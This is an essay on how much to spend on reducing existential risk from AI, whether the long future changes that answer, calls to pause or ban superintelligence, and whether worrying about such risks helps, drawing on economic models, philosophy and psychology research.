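During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year, when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. The Stanford economist Jones starts from this comparison in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He accepts that 4% may not have been the right response to Covid-19, so he builds a model to find the best amount to spend on reducing the risk from AI.

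In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of *T* years. At the end of it, either everyone dies or everyone lives on. If *z* is the total they have spent on safety, measured in years of GDP, then:

remaining risk = δ₀(1 − φ) + δ₀φ(1 − ξ)^*z*

δ₀ is the risk if people spend nothing, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. His main case assumes that δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both a half, the period is ten years, a life is worth $10 million, and future generations have no weight. People should keep spending to reduce the risk until another dollar would be worth as much to them in ordinary consumption.

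| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

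The model can also represent doubt about whether the problem is solvable. Because only the expected risk matters in the model, setting φ at 20% could mean either that people can certainly remove a fifth of the risk, or that there is a 20% chance the problem is solvable, in which case enough money would remove all of the risk. Under either reading, the best level of spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to 5.9%.

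Jones is unsure of all these figures, so he also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a starting risk from 0 to 2%, a removable share of that risk from none to all, and a life worth between $5 million and $15 million. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. A government has to choose one amount without knowing which run is closest to reality, so these averages are not recommendations.

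The percentages in this March 2025 draft also look too high by Jones's own standard. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, but it lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The gap seems to come from how the model handles time. Jones derives that the best spending is zero when ξ × *T* × *W* is less than 1, where *W* is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the main case *W* is 0.6, so the product is 3. But if a year's GDP eliminates half the removable risk, the benefit is worth 0.3 years of GDP, whether people spend the money over one year or ten. Without the factor of *T*, the product is 0.3, and the best spending in the main case is zero.

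The argument for spending holds again if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, *W* is 3 and the corrected product is 1.5, so some spending is worthwhile.

More effective spending would restore it too, but the two studies differ widely on how much spending reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley's plan would spend $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's American GDP, and they expect it to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's main case, the same share of GDP cuts the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley are assuming that money does roughly 20 times as much, partly because they include pandemics and nuclear war. Neither figure comes from measured results, but Shulman and Thornley could be right about the first few hundred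 billion dollars, since a government can start with the cheapest measures and Jones's curve has no especially cheap ones.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society should give up still more, at least 10% of its consumption every year, to avoid extinction by AI, even if the probability is as low as 1%. But they compare a world with the risk to one where the payments eliminate it completely. Their figure is therefore the most that a perfect solution would be worth, and a solution that might not work is worth less.

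### Whether the long future changes the answer

All these calculations leave out nearly everyone who might ever live. Humanity could last for millions of years, and many philosophers conclude that reducing the risk of extinction even slightly is worth more than almost anything else people could do. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't use this argument, because it would also support cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would remove a government that tried that.

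David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, disputes the arithmetic instead. He starts with a simple model in which the risk of extinction is *r* in every century and each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. The derivation is short:

1. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the expected value of all the centuries gives *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.
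2. That is the chance of surviving this century, 1 − *r*, multiplied by *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century and everything expected after it.
3. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving it by *fr*.
4. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, which equals *fv*.

The gain from cutting the risk by a fixed fraction does not depend on how large the risk is. If *r* is 20%, cutting it by a tenth adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5 centuries. If *r* is 2%, the same proportional cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50 centuries. Either way, the gain is a tenth of a century's value. People who think the danger is extreme must also think that humanity will probably not last long after escaping it once. If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, the gain is larger when the risk is low.

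Thorstad's result counts against the claim that the long future makes the reduction in risk worth vastly more than a tenth of the value of a century of human life. That tenth is still enormous, so the result doesn't weaken the cost-benefit case based on people alive today.

Thorstad then relaxes his assumptions. If each century is worth more than the last, in equal steps, the gain rises to *fv*/*r*, but with a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only half a century. If an action could instead somehow reduce the risk by a tenth in this and every future century, it would be worth about five-ninths of a century.

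The long future matters much more if the risk is high now but will soon fall, a view known as the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, *s*. The gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* becomes:

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The first part is never more than *fv*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future. With *r* at 20% and *f* at a tenth, Thorstad's figures are:

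| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

So anyone who relies on this reply must show that the dangerous period will be short and that the risk will then fall to almost nothing and stay there. In the case worth 160*v*, the risk falls 2,000-fold within two centuries.

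Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. One is that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so a united world would protect at most 20 times as many people as each of them does. Another is the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that as people become richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that this treats consumption as the cause of the danger, while most people who fear extinction blame particular technologies. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period. EA Forum's *Time of perils* reports that Shulman is more optimistic and expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural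 disasters.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics* quotes, replies that nobody has to show that the hypothesis is probable. On Thorstad's figures, a 1% chance of the case worth 160*v* raises the expected gain from 0.1*v* to about 1.7*v*. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the gain as exactly *fv*. But it makes the expected gain only 17 times larger, whereas certainty would make it 1,600 times larger. To reach an astronomical figure, a supporter needs either a larger chance or a much safer future.

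*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. A constant 20% risk implies a probability of survival so low that nobody could have the evidence for it.

### When the chance of success is tiny

Suppose the $1 billion programme has only one chance in a trillion of working. Saving the lives of present-day Americans would then justify spending about $3.40 on it, so its supporters have to count future people too. A blogger quoted in *Epistemics* mentions an estimate of 10⁵² happy future people. A 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving them all would be worth a trillion lives on average, which would outweigh anything anyone could do for people alive today.

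In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a large enough prize can outweigh any certain good, however small the chance of winning it. Some people accept this view. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the chance of creating infinite value in the far future is not zero, so if fanaticism is true, this chance outweighs everything else.

Others take this as a reason to ignore very small probabilities. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think the promise is, the stranger can raise the reward until handing over the wallet seems the better bet. Chappell is inclined to answer that the chance of a promise being true shrinks in proportion to its size. He finds the astronomical stakes in preventing extinction much more credible than the mugger's.

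In practice, estimates of tiny probabilities are also too unreliable for ranking projects. A funder could not learn from any evidence whether a project's chance of saving the world is 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻³⁰, yet the first figure makes its expected value 10 billion times higher. The project might equally have a 10⁻²⁰ chance of causing the disaster. A funder who follows such estimates will mostly reward whoever claims the highest stakes.

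Ignoring small chances goes wrong when many people act together. Suppose each of 340 million Americans pays $1,000 towards a $340 billion programme that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Each contribution changes humanity's chance of survival by about 1 in 340 billion. If everyone dismisses a chance that small, the programme never starts, and on average 340,000 more Americans die. The group should therefore consider the probability for the whole programme, which is one in a thousand and well within the range governments deal with in road safety.

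The same example shows why volunteers will not provide the money. A $1,000 contribution is worth about $10,000 to the country as a whole, but the improvement in the contributor's own chance of survival is worth less than a hundredth of a cent. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good, and governments usually pay for public goods through taxes.

An unknown probability is also different from one known to be tiny. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticises the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, and that people should therefore go ahead. If astronomers saw a vast alien spaceship approaching the Earth, not knowing what would happen would be a poor reason to relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance would not make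 the danger small either. The article also says that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% probability. That rule has a similar fault, because the answer depends on which claim the person happens to consider.

### Refusing to go ahead until safety is shown

Besides spending money, a society can decline to build the dangerous technology. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presented a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates.

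A rule like this would shift the burden of proof from critics, who usually have to show that a technology is dangerous, to developers, who would have to show that it is safe. Adopting the rule also doesn't require knowing whether the problem is solvable. If making superintelligence safe takes a great deal more work, the ban gives researchers time to do it. If nobody can make it safe, the ban stays in place and prevents the harm. The rule does worst if the technology would have been safe anyway, because the ban then delays the benefits without preventing any harm.

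How strict the rule is depends on what counts as showing safety. If regulators demanded a guarantee covering every possible system, the ban would be permanent, because the impossibility theorems about AI rule out such a guarantee. The statement's standard is a consensus, which is closer to what regulators want before they certify an aircraft. But reasons unrelated to the risk could prevent a consensus, for example if a few prominent scientists had staked their reputations on one side.

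The ban would also have to stop every developer, including those willing to break the law, because otherwise one of them would build the first superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute thinks less powerful AI tools could provide much of the benefit of superintelligence by helping with major problems. Signing the statement therefore means giving up whatever a superintelligence could do that those tools couldn't. How much that is is one of the main things opponents of a ban dispute.

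### The price of delay

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make the risk from superintelligence a subject of research, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that avoiding this risk could mean giving up a great deal. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die of something, and a superintelligence might find cures for ageing and disease. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the effects on people who already exist, and concludes that they should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. In many of his models, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

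An example with invented numbers shows how one could reach such a conclusion. Suppose someone can expect to live another 40 years, or 1,000 years if superintelligence arrives and goes well. Building it raises that person's life expectancy as long as the chance of immediate death is below 96%. Few people would accept a risk near that limit, because the last 900 years are worth much less to them than the first 40. Bostrom's fuller models allow for this.

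A short pause can improve the chances of people alive today. Suppose 1% of people die each year, and a successful launch would give long lives to everyone still alive. Launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and a year of safety work would reduce that to 15%. A person alive today then has an 80% chance of a long life if developers launch now and about 84.2% if they wait a year (99% of 85%). If a second year would reduce the risk only from 15% to 14.5%, waiting for it lowers the chance to about 83.8%. For the sake of people alive today, the developers should wait only one year. Someone who also cared about future generations would want them to wait the second year too, because reducing extinction risk by half a percentage point would matter more to them than the extra deaths.

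Economists have asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept for the benefits of AI, and their answers vary greatly with their assumptions. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) summarises his earlier work on AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone.

| Source and assumptions | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner: 30% annual growth, moderate risk aversion, extinction possible only when AI takes over | 0.28% |
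| Jones: extra income loses its value quickly as people get richer | 2% or less |
| Jones: the same, but AI also halves death rates | 25% |
| Jones: extra income loses its value slowly | 33% |

Jones explains the low figures by saying that people who already live comfortably would gain much less from a fourth television than from more years of life. The acceptable risk therefore rises steeply when AI is also expected to cure cancer and heart disease. For a person who cares only about staying alive, death from cancer and death from AI are equally bad, so only the total risk matters. The case for developing AI quickly thus depends much more on medicine than on wealth, and it is weaker if ordinary research, or AI well short of superintelligence, could produce the same cures a few years later.

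Bostrom doesn't claim to settle the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He notes at the start that other important factors would have to be considered, and that he set aside how to minimise existential risk. A reader in the online discussion of the paper feared that people would quote its surgery comparison as a reason to speed up, although the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that a person-affecting view may be one part of a more complex ethical view, and that it makes sense to study the parts separately. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the argument for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

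The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient accepts the risk of an operation for themselves, but a company that launches a superintelligence accepts risk for everybody, including healthy 20-year-olds who would rather wait and 80-year-olds who would not.

Delay can raise the risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* describes research in which faster technological progress lowers the total danger by bringing safety measures sooner. This is most plausible when the danger comes from the current stage of technology, because moving faster shortens people's exposure to it. It is less plausible when the danger comes from the next stage, such as a system that nobody has built yet. Other work that Jones cites, by Acemoglu and Lensman, finds that it can be best to postpone a technology if the harm it causes cannot be undone. Extinction is such a harm, whereas a society that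 waits can still go ahead later.

### When partial safety makes the failure worse

Spending money on safety and delaying a dangerous technology both seem at least to point in the right direction. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper with the subtitle *A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety work may do the opposite. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Their argument about AI has four premises:

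1. A safety failure will certainly happen, meaning an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because they don't become more dangerous after they are cleaned.

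Cappelen and his co-authors sort the possible replies into three groups. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and his co-authors give three reasons to doubt this. Safety always depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect reliability becomes harder to achieve the closer one gets to it, while causing damage takes no precision. And even if safety and danger stay evenly matched, danger will eventually exceed safety by chance. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make an unlimited catastrophe certain, and without the first premise, a safety measure might prevent the disaster altogether.

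A second group accepts that failures will happen but wants to limit the damage, like someone who puts a net under the climber. The paper grants that some measures both help prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she falls, so helping her up may be worthwhile after all. But the paper warns that limiting the damage may also encourage faster development, and that some harm, such as death, cannot be reversed.

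The third group looks beyond the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and somebody can save only the village. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first attack worse because the town becomes the first target. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case but reply that AI is different, because a disaster is not certain and an early failure might lead people to prevent later ones.

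As that reply shows, the argument depends on whether a safety measure also reduces the later risk. Suppose that without a certain measure, an early accident will kill 10,000 people, and governments may then halt development. If they don't, the next generation of AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone. If the measure works like chalk, it prevents the early accident but leaves the later risk at 20%. With 8 billion lives at stake, going without it would then mean fewer expected deaths if the accident has more than a 1 in 160,000 chance of bringing about a halt. If the measure also reduces the later risk to 10%, that chance would have to be more than 50%.

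The argument is strong against work that only makes current products reliable enough to sell, but much weaker against work that would also help with more powerful systems. It is also weaker once a failure would already be fatal. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a climber who is a hundred feet up gains nothing from falling now instead of later, although they add that an AI might do worse things than kill everyone.

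Nobody in the story suggests that the climber come down. If she is certain to fall, and falling from higher up is worse, the best advice is to stop climbing while she is still four feet up. Cappelen and colleagues say their argument might lead to policies such as bans on some AI research, limits on hardware, and moving effort away from certain kinds of safety work.

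## Whether feeling worried helps

The mildest version of the old argument is only that the feeling of worry is pointless, and a council could work out how much money and labour a risk deserves without any of its members feeling worried. Whether distress is pointless is a question about psychology, so the logical faults in the case against concern do not settle it. Distress would be useful if it got people to act, or made them look for a remedy that nobody had noticed.

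### Shantideva and Epictetus

In the *Bodhicaryavatara*, a long poem about the path to enlightenment, Shantideva asks, "If there's a remedy when trouble strikes, what reason is there for dejection?" He then asks what use there is "in being glum" about trouble that has no remedy (verse 6.10, Padmakara Translation Group).

Both questions are about unhappiness, and neither discourages effort. The Tibetan commentaries collected in Bodhicitta's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 6.10* make this explicit. In the fourteenth century, Sazang Mati told readers to discard unhappiness and work on the repair. In the nineteenth, Minyak Kunzang Sönam told them to "cast off despair and earnestly try to fix the situation".

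The verse's place in the poem supports this reading. Bodhicitta's *Chapter 6* explains that the chapter is about patience as a remedy for anger, which Shantideva thinks grows out of dejection, and that the next chapter is about diligence. In the previous verse, which the Buddhist magazine Tricycle prints in translation, he wants to protect his good spirits because he will not accomplish what he wishes if he becomes unhappy. So he objects to dejection partly because it gets in the way of work.

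The commentators mostly give examples of harm that has already happened. Kunzang Palden mentions a broken cup, whose owner can see whether glue will mend it. People facing a possible pandemic don't know which of Shantideva's two questions applies to them. A later Tibetan text on Lotsawa House, a website of Buddhist works in translation, restates the argument in terms of worry, which extends it to harms that may never happen. But it keeps the same two cases and contains no advice for someone who is unsure whether they can help.

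Shantideva sorts troubles into those with a remedy and those without, but the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, born about 55 CE, separates what is within our power from what is beyond it in every trouble. In *The Handbook*, he counts opinions, aims, desires and aversions as within our power, and body, property, reputation and office as beyond it. For people living below a hillside, whether they try to drain it is up to them, but whether it holds is not, even if they can influence it. His advice therefore applies even when nobody knows whether the problem is solvable.

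In *The Discourses of Epictetus*, Epictetus argues that we should take care in how we handle external things, even though the things themselves are indifferent. He compares life to a game of dice, in which the player can't control the throw but should use whatever turns up "with diligence and skill". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus (55–135 C.E.)* similarly describes his ideal as accepting fate completely while responding intelligently to one's duties.

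Like Epictetus, Gordon Seidoh Worley favours working hard while staying calm about the result. In *Best arguments against worrying about AI risk?*, he saw reason to stop worrying about AI but not to stop working on it. He thinks alignment is probably intractable because people cannot observe and measure human values well, so an AI cannot reason about them correctly. But he also thinks researchers can rule out many kinds of obviously misaligned AI, which would leave a smaller risk.

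### The case for anxiety

In *The Anxious Mind* (2018), the philosopher Charlie Kurth defends what he calls practical anxiety, the unease people feel when a choice matters and they are unsure what to do. It makes them pause, gather information and think again. Fear suits a danger that people have already identified, such as a charging bull, while anxiety suits one whose size or nature is still unclear, as is usually the case with a new technology.

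Kurth defends worry as both useful and fitting, but the argument against worry addresses only its usefulness. An emotion is fitting when it matches the situation, as grief fits the death of a friend even though it does nothing for the friend. When Shantideva asks what use it is to be glum, a defender of fitting emotions can reply that use isn't the only thing that counts. But this reply doesn't show that anyone should try to feel worse. Anxiety can fit a danger even when a person would do better without it, just as a joke can be funny even when laughing at it would be a bad idea.

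The claim that anxiety prompts inquiry matters more for a decision. Suppose a geologist has declared a slope safe but lies awake because one reading doesn't match the others. Her worry leads her to recheck the borehole, where she finds a layer of wet clay. A calm colleague might have missed it, but would have found it too if a rule required someone to recheck every odd reading. Anxiety is therefore most valuable where nobody has yet worked out what to check.

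Kurth does not defend anxiety that is out of proportion or about the wrong thing, and some people have a great deal of it. In *Exposing Worry's Deceit* (2020), LaFreniere and Newman asked 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent and excessive worry, to write down their worries and later check which had come true. About 91% of the worries had not. This doesn't prove that each worry was unreasonable, since it can be reasonable to worry about a landslide that has only a one in ten chance of happening. But people who expect disaster several times a day and are nearly always wrong learn little about real dangers from their anxiety.

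### Worry, fear and action

Health researchers have studied whether worried people do more to protect themselves. *Does worry about breast cancer predict screening behaviors?* (Hay, McCaul and Magnan, 2006) combined 12 studies of 3,342 women. Each study measured worry first and screening later, so the screening could not have caused the worry. Women who worried more were slightly more likely to be screened, with a correlation of 0.12. If half of the women were high worriers and half of all the women were screened, that correlation would mean about 56% of the high worriers were screened, compared with 44% of the others.

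Worry may not have caused even this small difference. Having a mother who had breast cancer gives a woman more reason to worry and her doctor more reason to send her for a scan. Still, the result counts against the idea that worry usually makes people avoid finding out.

Experiments on fear appeals, messages that describe a danger to change what people do, give better evidence about causes. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in all. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical person who saw one moved further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that the recommended action would work or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 when it did not. The meta-analysis found no conditions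 in which fear appeals backfired.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had reached a less favourable conclusion in *Threatening Communication*. They included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and people's belief that they could do something about it. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when that belief was high, by 0.31 standard deviations. Very few experiments met these conditions, so the estimate is uncertain. Attitudes and intentions are easier to change than behaviour, which may explain why the larger review found some effect even without a message that action works.

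These results suggest that the old argument is nearly backwards about solvable problems. Alarm seems to help most when people can do something, which is when it is supposed to be unnecessary. The argument is stronger for problems that people believe they cannot affect, where alarm seems to achieve less. However, a fear appeal contains facts as well as alarm, and people may respond to the facts, so a message could persuade someone to stop smoking without making them worry.

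Whether worry helps also depends on the kind of action. Vlasceanu, Doell, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented frightening facts about the climate to produce negative emotions. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention, but it reduced the number of real trees they earned for planting by doing a tedious task on screen. Sharing a post takes seconds and may relieve the feeling that prompted it, while earning trees took sustained effort, which is closer to what most serious risks require.

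In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. But *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper from the European think tank CFG and two partner organisations, argues that messages about existential risk have not led to sustained organised action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. Messages about nearer harms, such as losing a job, raise concern more.

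The research on fear appeals suggests another explanation, which is that a warning about human extinction usually leaves an ordinary reader with nothing to do, whereas a warning about lung cancer comes with an obvious action. Campaigners could test this by adding a specific request, such as asking readers to support a particular bill.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Even useful worry about one risk could leave people less worried about others if they have only a limited supply of worry. Psychologists call this idea the finite pool of worry. The Covid-19 pandemic provided a test because it gave everyone a large new worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) compared the answers of 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020, and found no sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite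 Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*, found that as people's attention to the virus rose, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about climate change did not.

Critics of the AI debate similarly argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

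The paper questions the premise about hype. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the paper attributes both the money and the fears to the success of ChatGPT. It adds that more investment need not be a distraction, since it could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the effect on individuals. The experiments were run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

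The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment, but this effect was weaker in the third and not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The headlines did not consistently lower ratings of immediate harms.

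In the second experiment, however, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, people who had read those headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. People in all groups still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

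*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study to support a stronger claim, that worries about AI usually reinforce each other. The first experiment fits this claim, but the later ones give it little support. The safer reading is that a few minutes of alarming headlines leave people about as worried about present harms as before. Years of such headlines could have a different effect.

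Institutions may also behave differently from individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, accepts that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but points out that they don't show what happens to funding, regulators' attention and the choice of experts. A parliament that spends a day debating one bill cannot spend that day on another, whereas a person can worry about two things in the same evening. If one concern does crowd out another, the effect is more likely to appear in budgets and timetables than in surveys of how people feel.

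### A worry tree with a third branch

Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and action, has a tool that starts from the old argument's own question. Therapists call it the worry tree, and many versions follow one by Gillian Butler and Tony Hope in their self-help book *Managing Your Mind*. A person who notices a worry goes through these steps:

1. Write down what the worry is about.
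2. Ask, "Can I do anything about this?"
3. If the answer is no, let the worry go and turn to something else.
4. If the answer is yes, decide what to do, how and when.
5. Do it now if possible, or put it in the diary, and then let the worry go.

The worry helps here before the person drops it, because it prompts them to ask whether they can do anything, and a "yes" leads to a plan. That fits the evidence on fear appeals, in which alarm had more effect when people could act. But like Shantideva's argument, the tree allows only two answers, and for most large risks the answer is "perhaps".

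A third branch can deal with "perhaps" by setting a limited action and a date to review it. For example, a resident of the town below the unstable hillside can't buy drains and doesn't know whether the council will listen to her. She decides to spend two evenings writing to councillors and packing an emergency bag, and to review her plan on 1 March, when the geologists will publish new measurements. She also decides what would make her review it sooner, such as a crack in the road. Until one of these things happens, she has no new information and no decision to make, so more worry would not protect her.

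The review date keeps her from dismissing the problem for good on a belief that may be wrong. The limit on her action should depend on how much the action could reduce the expected loss, because the strength of a feeling is a poor measure of that. Someone who set the limit by fear, and was terrified of flying but relaxed about driving, would spend their effort on the safer form of travel.

Letting go of a worry is the hardest step, and few people can do it just by deciding to. Postponing the worry may be easier. Brosschot and van der Doef (2006) had 171 secondary school pupils record their worries for six days, and asked half of them to save their worrying for a fixed half-hour each day. Those pupils reported fewer physical complaints, such as headaches, at the end. The study was short and relied on self-reports, but the method is free to try.

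Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gives similar advice in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. He thinks AI is very likely to destroy everything of value if people build AGI fairly soon, yet he tells readers to save for retirement, have children if they want them, and live a normal life. He cites nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation who didn't pay into their pensions during the Cold War because they didn't expect to live to collect them. A normal future may still arrive, and people who have given up everything for one prediction find it hard to admit they were wrong. He also thinks that burnout and existential angst make people less useful, and that they may need their health and savings if a chance to help comes later.

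Mowshowitz still wants people to try to improve the odds, but he warns them to choose their actions carefully. He thinks most people who go to work in AI to help end up making the systems more capable, which increases the danger. A worried person wants to do something, and almost any action brings some relief, so it is worth asking first whether they would still find the action sensible if they were calm.
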